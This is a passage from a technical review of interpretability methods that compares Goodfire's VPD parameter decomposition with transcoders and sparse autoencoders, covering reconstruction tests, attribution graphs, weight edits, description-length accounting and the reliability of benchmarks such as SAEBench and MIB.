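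The collapse could also come from unfamiliar inputs, because a transcoder trained only on clean activations may behave unpredictably on distorted ones. But the single-layer PLTs were also trained only on clean activations, each on its own, so they could not learn to correct other transcoders' errors. With all four in place, their degradation was 0.56 to 0.99, far below the 2.9 to 3.5 of the PLTs trained together. Unfamiliar inputs alone therefore cannot explain the collapse. Training together must have either changed what the transcoders compute, as Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) argue, or pushed their outputs so far from the original activations that the next transcoder could not use them. Either would make the transcoders poor descriptions of the individual MLPs.

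VPD's stability is harder to interpret, and the researchers offer two explanations for it. First, VPD's parts sum to the original weights and run through the model's own nonlinearities, so keeping only some of them retains part of the MLP's own computation rather than substituting a new function. Second, VPD masks random subsets of the matrices during training, which creates conditions similar to both clean-input and error-propagating replacement.

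Only the first reason is specific to parameter decomposition. Researchers could also train transcoders on a random mixture of the three modes, so that they couldn't rely on a fixed pattern of errors. If these transcoders were as stable as VPD at the same sparsity, VPD's stability would be due to varied training. If they remained unstable, or became stable only with much greater degradation, using the original weights would be the better explanation. The published comparison lacks this control, because it compares transcoders trained in one mode each with a decomposition trained under many kinds of masking.

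VPD's degradation also varies too little with the number of MLPs replaced. Small, unrelated errors in different layers roughly add up, so replacing four MLPs should cause about four times as much degradation as replacing one. The single-layer PLTs come close to this. Four times their individual degradation is 0.52 to 0.76, and the measured range was 0.56 to 0.99. For VPD, replacing one MLP causes an average degradation of at least 0.32, and replacing all four causes at most 0.42.

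The whole-model test supports the same conclusion. Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above 0 in all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23, less than the 0.32 to 0.42 for the MLPs alone. The omissions in different places may partly cancel, so that removing unimportant subcomponents everywhere does less harm than removing them from only one layer. Such cancellation would be a fault by VPD's own standard that unimportant subcomponents can be ablated freely.

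The discrepancy may have a more mundane explanation, such as different evaluation texts or a different way of applying the masks. Measuring the loss on one set of texts while masking the matrices one after another would settle the question. Until then, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between VPD and a transcoder deserve little weight, because VPD's results differ by that much between two tests that should be closely related.

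Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) say VPD's higher degradation in clean-input mode is expected of a faithful decomposition, since a model that compensates for a particular pattern of errors should do better than one that doesn't. That is plausible for these transcoders, but a decomposition can also score worse because it has missed something. VPD's internal activations do drift from the original model's when only the important parts remain. With each subcomponent scaled by its importance, the squared error on the hidden activations was 0.85, about twice the 0.41 under random masks.

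### How fair the test was

VPD was trained on far more data than the locally trained transcoders. Its main run took 400,000 steps, each on 64 texts of 512 tokens, for a total of about 13 billion tokens. This is about 26 times the 500 million used for the transcoders. Paulo and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion. A small transcoder may learn most of what it can from 500 million tokens, but one with 32,000 latents includes many that are rarely active and get little training. Training a few of the local transcoders for longer would show how much of VPD's lead over them is due to the difference in data.

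VPD also used more computation, largely because of the network that predicts causal importances. Training this network alone took about 70 times as much computation as training a set of four PLTs with 32,000 latents each, using the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens as a rough measure.

When Cao and colleagues recast a transcoder as a parameter decomposition, the response to a latent's read vector determines both whether the corresponding part is active and how strongly it writes. A PLT's active parts therefore depend on one activation vector, at one layer and one position. VPD instead selects active parts with the importance network, which takes a much broader input.

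When this network selects parts for the first MLP, it has access to the next token and to the last layer's activations, which nearly determine the original model's prediction. None of the three sparsity counts accounts for this selection step. Some of VPD's accuracy could therefore come from using this information to select parts rather than from better parts. Random and adversarial masks limit this effect in training, but not in the comparison with transcoders, which keeps only the selected parts.

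A useful control would limit VPD's importance network to the activations at each subcomponent's own layer and position. Like SPD's tiny networks, it would miss cancellations in later layers, so it would probably mark more subcomponents as important. Comparing the two versions of VPD would show how much of its sparsity depends on information from later layers. A complementary test would give the transcoders a selector with access to the same activations as VPD's original importance network.

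Other features of the design put VPD at a disadvantage. VPD was never trained to be accurate with only the important parts in place, whereas the output-trained transcoders were trained on exactly the task on which they did best. A separate transcoder was trained for each level of sparsity, while VPD's results came from one decomposition evaluated at several importance thresholds. VPD also had to decompose the attention matrices, although the comparison covered only the MLPs.

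A version of VPD trained on this test would probably beat every transcoder in the study, because it could then trivially reach a near-perfect score. The test is therefore weak evidence of which method captures more of the model's computation.

The team that developed VPD also ran the comparison. They tuned VPD's settings throughout the project but used a single learning rate and batch size for all the transcoders, regardless of type or dictionary size. Bart Bussmann, the co-author who trained the transcoders and analysed the reconstruction results, was experienced in this area, having led the work that introduced BatchTopK. Still, the team had more reason to improve VPD than to improve the transcoders. They did report the comparison in which VPD lost its lead, and they released their code and training logs, so others can rerun the test with better transcoders.

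### The indirect link to sparse autoencoders

None of these runs included an SAE, and the GPT-4 figure comes from another team, model and layer. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained VPD and an SAE on the same language model and compared their reconstruction, and no one appears to have independently repeated the comparison of VPD with transcoders. The remaining evidence is indirect. Other researchers have compared SAEs with transcoders, which might link SAEs to VPD if their results agreed.

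An SAE trained on an MLP's output receives the same vector it has to reconstruct, so a low error is weaker evidence of how the MLP works than the same error from a transcoder.

Paulo and colleagues tested three language models besides Pythia 160M. The table gives the percentage rise in prediction loss. Skip transcoders are transcoders with an added linear shortcut.

| Model | Active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
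|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The SAE beat the plain transcoder in both available comparisons, and the skip transcoder beat the SAE in all five. However, the plain transcoder did worse with 64 active latents than with 32. More active latents should allow a better fit, so this suggests that its training was noisy or incomplete. The gap of 0.13 percentage points in the first row may therefore mean little.

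The number of active latents also excludes the skip transcoder's shortcut. In Pythia 160M, the shortcut is a full matrix of about 590,000 parameters, used on every input, while the 32 active latents have about 49,000. The skip transcoder reconstructs better partly because this large dense matrix produces some of the output, and Paulo and colleagues leave a closer analysis of the matrix to future work. VPD also has a dense part, the remainder, but the researchers test VPD without it.

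*DifFRACT* (2026) makes a more closely matched comparison, though in an image generator. It tests three blocks of FLUX.1 [schnell], each with separate image and text streams, for six locations in total. At each location, the researchers trained three transcoders and three SAEs with the same architecture and training setup, so that only the input differed. The transcoders balanced sparsity and error similarly or modestly better at all six. Error was measured as the squared difference from the MLP's output, so the comparison doesn't show which method would better preserve the finished image.

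Transcoders had a clearer advantage in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a network whose MLPs have known parts. Each MLP keeps only its $K$ most active neurons:

$$y=V_\text{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_\text{in}x)).$$

The output is therefore always a sum of at most $K$ known directions, the columns of $V_\text{out}$. The researchers gave each method 8,192 latents, one for each direction, so either could in principle represent all of them. The transcoder did better on every measure, including the match to the true directions. This held with $K$ set to 4 or 16 and under two other sparsity rules. The researchers trained three seeds for each setting.

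The transcoder does better, even though only the SAE receives its target as input, because this MLP has the same form as a transcoder. A transcoder with $V_\text{in}$ as its encoder and $V_\text{out}$ as its decoder would reproduce the layer exactly. An SAE has to infer from the output alone which neurons were active, which is hard when their write directions overlap. Ordinary MLPs have many active neurons and don't share the transcoder's form, so the transcoder's advantage may not carry over to them.

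We can't rank VPD and SAEs from these results. VPD reconstructed better than locally trained transcoders on one small model, but the SAE also reconstructed better than the plain transcoder on Pythia 160M, so either could be better. Where transcoders beat SAEs, as in *Sparse Transformer*, the results would suggest that VPD beats SAEs too. But that inference combines results from different networks and different measures of error, and VPD's advantage over transcoders disappears when the transcoders are trained on the final output.

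## Tests of meaning, circuits and editing

A decomposition that reconstructs a model well is of little use if nobody can tell what its parts do. Besides measuring reconstruction, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) checked whether VPD's subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text, used them to trace how the model makes particular predictions, and rewrote one by hand to change the model's behaviour.

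### Spotting the odd example

In intruder detection, a language model judge reads five snippets of text. Four of them activate the same part of the decomposition, and the judge has to pick out the fifth, the intruder, which does not. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The intruder is easy to find if the part responds only to opening brackets, for example, but hard to find if it responds to several unrelated things.

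The test doesn't rely on written descriptions of the parts, which is useful because the automatic labels for VPD were sometimes wrong. For example, two query subcomponents tend to be active just after the first token of a text, but their labels omitted this.

For VPD, the researchers used causal importance to decide whether a subcomponent was active. The subcomponents looked much more coherent, with sharply higher scores, when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. With this filter, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

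Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) defend the filter by arguing that subcomponents with weak importances hardly affect the model's predictions. In the reconstruction study, dropping the subcomponents with importances of 0.1 or less raised the prediction loss by only 0.01. BatchTopK also filters the transcoders by dropping their weaker latents.

But the loss is averaged over the whole model, while intruder detection tests individual parts. A subcomponent could have low importance at most positions where it is active, and the judge would then see only its strongest uses after filtering. A fairer comparison would also remove the transcoders' weakest activations until their loss rises by the same 0.01.

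The importance network may also account for some of the coherence. One query subcomponent in the second layer responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is causally important mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is". The distinction is real, because a query has an effect only if it matches a key earlier in the text. However, the subcomponent's own read vector does not make this distinction, and transcoders have no importance network. Repeating the test with the subcomponents' direct responses to their inputs would show how coherent they are without the importance network.

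A high interpretability score would not show that a part is one of the network's mechanisms. Many of the SAE latents that Paulo and Belrose did not find again when training with another seed were also easy to interpret.

### Tracing two predictions

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this prompt, keeping as few subcomponents as possible while preserving this one prediction. They then drew an attribution graph, in which an arrow from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ has the strength

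$$\mathrm{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'}.$$

Here $a$ is a subcomponent's response to its input, $g$ is its importance, and the star means that the derivative leaves out any influence that passes through other subcomponents. If $c'$ has a response of 4 and an importance of 1, and each unit of its response directly adds 0.5 to the response of $c$, the arrow's strength is 2. Like APD's attributions, these strengths rely on gradients and can be too low where a function is nearly flat.

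Learning the importances without an adversary left only six subcomponents, which formed two readable pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position through the last layer's attention. The other detects the verb "lost" and makes an object pronoun more likely. The six are enough to produce "her" on their own, with a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. But a search for damaging masks over the other subcomponents finds some that lower the probability to less than 0.0005. The six leave out the parts of the model that suppress competing predictions.

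Training against damaging masks gave a graph of 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under a four-step search. This graph is more faithful but still incomplete, and the researchers did not try to understand all of it. The corresponding graph for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents, 95 of them shared with the first. The six-part version for "prince" predicts "his" even on the princess prompt, which suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

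In the second case, the model has to predict the closing angle bracket after "v" in "< u , v >". The adversarially trained graph has 158 subcomponents, and the two with the largest direct effects on the answer are in the MLPs of the last two layers. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) removed these and several groups of attention subcomponents from the original model.

| Removed from the model | Probability of ">" |
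|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| MLP subcomponent in the third layer | 0.243 |
| MLP subcomponent in the fourth layer | 0.158 |
| Both MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |
| Attention output subcomponents in the second layer | 0.015 |
| Attention output subcomponents in the third layer | 0.02 |
| Attention output subcomponents in the fourth layer, except one | 0.498 |

Without the two MLP subcomponents, the model still predicts a closing delimiter but favours others, such as a round bracket, over the angle bracket. The two subcomponents therefore seem to help choose the kind of bracket. The third layer's attention also helps, since removing its output subcomponents raises the probability of a round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279.

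The two MLP subcomponents also act almost independently on this prompt. Removing the one in the fourth layer divides the odds of ">" (its probability relative to everything else) by about 6.4, and removing the other divides them by about 3.8. If the effects were independent, removing both would divide the odds by about 24, and the measured factor is 25. This is the sort of result one would expect from weight linearity, but one pair on one prompt is little evidence for it.

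These ablations show that the prediction depends on these two pieces of the weights, but not that the pieces are the only valid way to divide the matrices. Suppose one matrix adds 4 to the score of ">". Its two parts might contribute 3 and 1 in one exact split, and 2 and 2 in another. Removing any of these four parts lowers the probability of ">", so ablation can't determine which split is right. Removing a part of a random split could also lower it, and the researchers did not report the same ablations for random splits or for neurons.

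The evidence would be stronger if removing a subcomponent affected angle brackets in many texts and little else, while removing parts of rival splits had broader effects. The seed study raises the same issue, since another VPD run often finds noticeably different subcomponents. Researchers could trace this prediction in several runs to see whether the same steps recur even when the individual vectors do not.

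Attribution graphs are also only partial explanations. Each graph records how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

### Attention spread over several heads

Parameter decomposition has its clearest advantage in scope when applied to attention. The model has six attention heads in each layer. Each head computes a query and a key at every position, and the dot product of one position's query with an earlier position's key sets how much information moves from the earlier position to the later one. The model stores the query matrices of all six heads as one matrix, which VPD decomposes as a whole. A subcomponent's write vector therefore has a separate block of 128 numbers for each head, and one subcomponent can act in all six heads at once.

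Apart from the remainder, the attention score in head $h$ is then a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

$$\sum_{c,c'}(V_{Q,c}\cdot x)\,\bigl(U^h_{Q,c}\cdot R_\tau U^h_{K,c'}\bigr)\,(V_{K,c'}\cdot x'),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the activations at the later and the earlier position and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. Researchers can delete one pair's term and see how the attention changes.

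Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) used this formula to study how the second layer attends to the previous token. One head does this most clearly, with about 60% of its attention there, but others do it too. They found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent whose term, in several heads, is large at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. The pair appears to determine which positions the heads attend to, and there are weak signs that the heads copy different information from those positions.

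The ablation is good evidence that the pair controls this behaviour in several heads. The researchers also measured the size of the write vectors in each head, but this is much weaker evidence because VPD's subcomponents span all the heads by default. The training loss also favours such subcomponents. If six single-head parts read the same direction and are always needed together, merging them into one cuts their importance penalty to a sixth. The merged part has rank one only because the heads share a read direction, which is a fact about the weights. Whether it counts as one mechanism or six depends on the penalty.

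The example is also weak because its query and key subcomponents are causally important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, which hardly fits the idea of a mechanism that the network uses on only some inputs. They also come from the layer with by far the fewest live subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) suspect that this layer's decomposition is "somewhat pathological", partly because its MLP subcomponents interact unusually often.

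Activation methods explain less about attention. Circuit tracing with transcoders usually takes the attention patterns from the original model as given. The resulting graph can show what moved between two positions, but not why the model attended from one to the other. Kamath and colleagues extended these graphs to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), but Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) say that Kamath's team did not find a way to divide attention into units that span several heads.

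Goodfire's *Paper Summary* goes further and claims that no earlier method could automatically identify attention computations spread over several heads. VPD's developers make this claim without testing its attention subcomponents against those of another method. They also do not discuss Lorsa, a low-rank sparse decomposition of attention that Zhengfu He and colleagues published in 2025. The attention results show that VPD can find interpretable parts that span heads, but they do not show that it finds better ones than a method designed for attention.

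### Editing emoticons

If a subcomponent is a separable mechanism, changing it should change one behaviour and leave others unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) found six subcomponents in the second matrix of the third layer's MLP that are active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on the same character elsewhere. They edited one of them so that the model would complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

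They left the read vector $V$ alone and replaced the write vector $U$ with

$$U_{\text{new}}=-\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|},$$

where $u_o$ is the direction that raises the model's score for "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's response to emoticons is negative. With $\alpha=3$ and a response of −2, the edited subcomponent adds 6 units in the direction of "o".

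The edit worked, and the researchers compared it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small low-rank change to a matrix. They trained the LoRA versions to predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon and to leave other predictions unchanged. They used two measures of side effects based on the KL divergence from the original model, one over the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon's first character and one over text from the whole dataset.

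| LoRA training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA better | Manual edit better |
| 947 | LoRA better | LoRA better |

LoRA edits better when it has enough examples. The manual edit is easier to understand and needed no further training after the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) think it could be useful where labelled examples are scarce. They say they "cherry picked" this case because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. They also say that a better choice of write vector might reduce the side effects.

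The comparison also relies on the subcomponent's own activity to identify emoticons. The researchers used examples where it was active to train the LoRA, and measured success only at positions where it was active. Any emoticons it missed didn't count against either method. Six subcomponents respond to emoticons, so this one could plausibly have missed some, and the test doesn't establish Goodfire's claim that the edited model turns all emoticons into surprised faces. Researchers could test that claim on a set of emoticons labelled without VPD.

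The edit is also weak evidence that the subcomponent was a mechanism, because it discards the original write vector and requires only a read vector that reliably detects emoticons. A transcoder latent that detected emoticons equally well might support the same edit if it were made to write towards "o" whenever it was active.

### Decomposing only what a task needs

A later editing experiment kept the original write vectors. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduced Targeted Parameter Decomposition, which looks only for the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen set of inputs. Sharkey also co-authored VPD, so this is the same group developing its method further.

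Ordinary parameter decomposition on a narrow dataset leaves much of each part undetermined, because the chosen inputs produce activations in only some directions and what a part does in the other directions doesn't affect the loss. The targeted method therefore trains on the chosen inputs and general text together. The subcomponents must reproduce the output on the chosen inputs while an adversary removes the remainder, which stays fully in place on general text. The loss penalizes importances on both kinds of input, which moves any mechanism that the chosen inputs don't use into the remainder and discourages the subcomponents from interfering with other text.

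When the target was three features of the 100-feature compressed-computation toy network, the method found the expected three input-matrix parts. It needed about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the language model that VPD had decomposed. They found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation of the full run, which had found 9,972. A model made only of these 1,638 subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but failed on other languages, where the divergence was at least 2. Removing a few hand-picked subcomponents made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on other languages unchanged. They could not remove all 1,638, because the model also uses many of them elsewhere.

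Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the targeted run matched or exceeded the full run's accuracy. Its adversarial error was 0.45, with about 90 subcomponents active per position. The full run's figures come from general text, which is more varied than CSS, so the targeted run's lower error doesn't show that its subcomponents are better.

A targeted decomposition finds different parts from a full one. When the targets were only "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the method found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same inputs. One reason is that narrow data lets parts merge. If two subcomponents of one matrix always respond to the chosen inputs with values of 2 and 3, a single part that writes $2U_1+3U_2$ can replace both. Targeting can also miss directions of a higher-rank mechanism that the chosen inputs never reach. In SPD's five-feature toy network with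 an identity layer, targeting one feature recovered only the slice of the layer that copies that feature, but targeting three recovered the whole layer.

Two targeted runs with different seeds agreed well, especially in their read vectors. Of the 77 subcomponents, 69 also had a strong match in at least one run that targeted a single prompt. The narrow target probably makes agreement easier, so these results are weak evidence about whether a full decomposition is unique.

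For the editing experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey used a larger model with 12 layers, which normally completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They chose two pairs of subcomponents, each with one subcomponent specific to "numpy" and one to "pandas". Within each pair, they swapped and rescaled the write vectors and left the read vectors in place. The edited model completed the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np", including inside ordinary code. Its predictions on general text barely changed, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for other reasons.

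This is a harder test than the emoticon edit because it succeeds only if the read vectors detect the right prompts and the original write vectors carry the right answers, and nothing in the training loss rewards swapping. The researchers tried only these two pairs, so they did not select a success from many attempts. They caution that short memorised phrases are easy to edit and that knowledge about the world will probably be harder. They did not compare the swap with LoRA or a transcoder-based edit.

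Deleting knowledge is also a problem if the model stores it twice, because the decomposition can miss one copy. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network in which either of two attention layers could copy the input, and their method missed many of the attention subcomponents. The minimality penalty favours keeping only one copy, and free ablation does not prevent this because the output stays correct with or without the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey also found preliminary signs of missed copies in the CSS decomposition, but not in the 12-layer one. The full decomposition has the same weakness because it uses the same kind of penalty.

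## Designs for a fair comparison

A method can do well on one test at the expense of another. The transcoders that compensated for one another's errors preserved the model's predictions but described its individual layers badly. Singular value decomposition gives the same parts on every run, even when they are the wrong ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE of unlimited size could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, yet give no useful insight into the model.

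To call one method superior, researchers need to combine the competing criteria in a common unit. Failing that, they need several measures, fixed in advance, on which that method never scores worse than the other.

### Description length as a common unit

One candidate for the unit is description length, the number of bits a sender needs to pass an explanation to a receiver. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs. If $L_0$ latents are active out of a dictionary of $D$, and each value takes $B$ bits, the message for one token needs at most about

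$$L_0\,(\log_2 D+B)\ \text{bits}.$$

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify an active latent, and $B$ is the number needed to give its value. An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7-bit values needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, although the SAE's reconstruction is less exact, capturing 93% of the variance.

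Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a lookup table with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. They put its message length at 13,993 bits, but that figure seems to come from multiplying the two bracketed terms in their formula instead of adding them. Adding 1,999 bits for the index and 7 for the value gives 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest message, but the lookup table's message is now shorter than that of the raw activations. The main objection to the table is that its dictionary would need about $10^{602}$ entries, which the formula leaves out.

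Description length and the average number of active latents can rank dictionaries differently. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. A dictionary with one latent per feature has 0.2 active latents on average. If a third latent replaces those two on inputs that contain both features, the average falls to 0.19, so the split dictionary is sparser. But the shortest code that treats each latent separately grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input. Splitting shortens the code only if the features occur together often. For example, if both are present on 8% of inputs, splitting shortens the code from 0.938 to 0.685 bits per input.

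Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs that had equal reconstruction error on handwritten digits. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits from the dataset, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

### Charging for the dictionary and the selecting network

To compare transcoders with VPD, the total also has to include the dictionary and any network that selects the active parts. These are one-time costs, so each token bears a share:

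$$\text{bits per token}=\sum_{\text{active}}\log_2 D+B\,n_{\text{val}}+\frac{b\,(n_{\text{dict}}+n_{\text{sel}})}{N}.$$

Here $n_{\text{val}}$ is the number of values in the message, $n_{\text{dict}}$ and $n_{\text{sel}}$ are the counts of numbers stored in the dictionary and the selecting network, $b$ is the number of bits per stored number, and $N$ is the number of tokens over which those bits are spread.

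For one MLP layer of the 67-million-parameter model, a transcoder with 16 active latents out of 4,096 needs $16\times12=192$ bits for the indices and 112 bits for the values, at 7 bits each. VPD starts with 3,072 subcomponents for the layer's first matrix and 3,584 for the second. Its main run averaged about 8.5 active subcomponents per matrix, but the MLP matrices may differ from that average, so the table includes both 8 and 16. VPD's message needs values only for the first matrix, because the receiver can use them to calculate the neurons' outputs and then the responses in the second matrix.

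The figures in the table are based on 8 bits per stored number and a million tokens. VPD's importance network has about 539 million weights and serves 24 matrices, so the comparison assigns a twelfth of its size to the layer's two matrices. A transcoder selects its latents with its encoder, which is already part of its dictionary.

| Costs included | Transcoder, 16 active | VPD, 8 active per matrix | VPD, 16 active per matrix |
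|---|---|---|---|
| Indices | 192 | 187 | 374 |
| Indices and values | 304 | 243 | 486 |
| Indices, values and dictionary | 354 | 448 | 691 |
| All four costs | 354 | 807 | 1,050 |

With 8 active subcomponents per matrix, VPD has a shorter description than the transcoder before the dictionary is included, but a longer one after. The longer total depends on counting unused subcomponents. If three quarters of the layer's subcomponents are never used, as in the model as a whole, the sender can omit them, which shortens both the dictionary and the indices. The total in the third row then falls from 448 to about 262, below the transcoder's.

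The number of tokens matters just as much. When spread over a billion tokens, the dictionary and the selecting network together add less than one bit per token, so VPD with 8 active parts per matrix regains its lead. For the same reason, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) leave the dictionary out of their formula for grouping subcomponents.

Strictly speaking, the last row double-counts for VPD, because it includes both the indices and the network that selects them. A receiver who has the indices doesn't need that network, and a receiver who has the network and the model's activations can calculate the indices. The indices should be counted if the explanation is a record of what happened on past inputs, and the network if it is meant to predict which parts will matter on a new input. When predicting, the receiver can also calculate the values, so over a million tokens the transcoder needs 50 bits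 per token and VPD needs 564.

By the same measure, the original MLP layer needs only 38 bits per token and makes no errors. A short description of the numbers that determine an output is therefore not enough for interpretability, since the original network already provides one. An interpretability measure should count the computation a person has to follow. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) concede that VPD does not minimise that computation. It shortens the description of the weights used on an input, which they call "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation, and they still lack a principled measure of simplicity.

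Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that people can understand an explanation only if they can interpret its parts separately and add those interpretations together to explain the whole. This condition helps to explain the gap. A transcoder's active latents meet it in their effect on the output, but VPD's subcomponents may not, because they can interact at the neurons. Eight subcomponents form 28 pairs, and the table doesn't count any of these interactions.

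Researchers also cannot add the prediction error to the total, because the sum would be lowest for an explanation with no parts. One active transcoder latent takes 19 bits to describe, while an increase of 0.42 in prediction loss adds only 0.6 bits per token. A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would need only 15.6 bits per token to encode a text. Description lengths are comparable only between explanations with the same error, which the columns of the table do not guarantee.

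### What the SAE benchmarks got right and wrong

Description length does not yet settle the comparison, so researchers also need several separate measures. SAEBench is the most extensive attempt to provide them for SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures. These included reconstruction, the accuracy of written explanations, and whether a concept such as a person's profession corresponds to a few latents.

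Good reconstruction did not predict good scores on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the leading types but did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsities. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. They also recommend comparing methods over a range of sparsities, since many scores vary with the number of active latents.

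Model size also affected the results. Matryoshka SAEs were better at isolating unwanted associations in Gemma 2 2B, but not in Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that small models represent the tested concepts too weakly. The model decomposed with VPD is even smaller, so several of these tests might reveal little about it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later found that some of SAEBench's measures were faulty. Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and compared them with a perfect "oracle" that used 4,096 of the true features and their exact values. One SAEBench measure, spurious correlation removal, tests how well deleting a few latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession. At the measure's standard setting, the oracle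 scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 500 latents, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

Random variation was a problem even for some of the sounder measures. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores separated the variants reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. On nine others, a different variant scored best with each seed. The most reliable test of meaning checked whether a few latents could identify a concept, using 113 datasets instead of the original version's five. Chanin's results suggest that researchers should test a score on known answers before using it to rank methods.

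*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is designed to compare methods of different kinds. It uses four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and replaces activations inside a model with those from a second, altered input. The input pairs are fixed, so every method is tested with the same interventions. The benchmark includes four public language models and one that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit.

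For circuits, the benchmark measures what share of the model's preference for the right answer survives when only a fraction $k$ of the connections remain. If $f(k)$ is that share, there are two scores:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

The first score rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the second penalises departures from the full model in either direction. VPD's six-part graph for "The princess lost" shows why both are useful. It favoured "her" more strongly than the full model did, so it could do well on the first score and badly on the second. The second score is closer to measuring how the model computes its answer.

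The benchmark's other half tests whether researchers can use a method's features to change one concept inside the model and get the expected change in behaviour. A method that learns from labelled examples did best, and SAE features did no better than the individual entries of the activation vector. But SAEs clearly beat individual entries on SAEBench's test of identifying concepts, so directions that are better for detecting a concept may be no better for controlling it.

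VPD does not fit this benchmark as it stands, because the benchmark's circuits consist of neurons, attention heads and the connections between them, or of larger modules. Researchers could adapt the benchmark by replacing the response of a subcomponent or a transcoder latent with its value on the altered input. This would test both methods on an intervention that neither was trained on.

### Neurons, singular vectors and random parts

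Comparing two learned decompositions shows which did better. Finding out whether either was worth learning requires comparing them with baselines that take almost no effort to produce.

Neurons are the most obvious baseline for an MLP. Each has a read vector, a nonlinearity and a write vector, as does a transcoder latent. *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, a blog post of untested ideas, treats the original MLP as a rough transcoder for this reason and suggests starting a transcoder's training from the MLP's own weights. Under the table's assumptions, the budget for 16 transcoder latents allows about 17 active neurons. An ordinary MLP probably needs many more to reach the same accuracy. The number is easy to measure, but the VPD study's reconstruction comparison did not include it. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) do mention work by the research lab Transluce arguing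 that neurons give more economical accounts than researchers had thought.

Singular vectors are the corresponding baseline for a single weight matrix. Researchers could train VPD's importance network to choose among the fixed rank-one parts these vectors define. If the result matched VPD's sparsity and error, learning new subcomponents would not have improved either measure.

A baseline with random parts shows how much of a method's score depends on training those parts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which either the read vectors or the write vectors kept their random starting values. These SAEs scored only 3% to 8% below fully trained ones at identifying a concept from five latents. SAEs whose write vectors could move only slightly from their random starting points preserved the language model's predictions about as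 well as ordinary trained SAEs, and sometimes better. Either high scores are too easy to get, or much of an SAE's performance does not depend on finding particular directions. A method has to beat this baseline clearly before its score counts as evidence for the directions it found.

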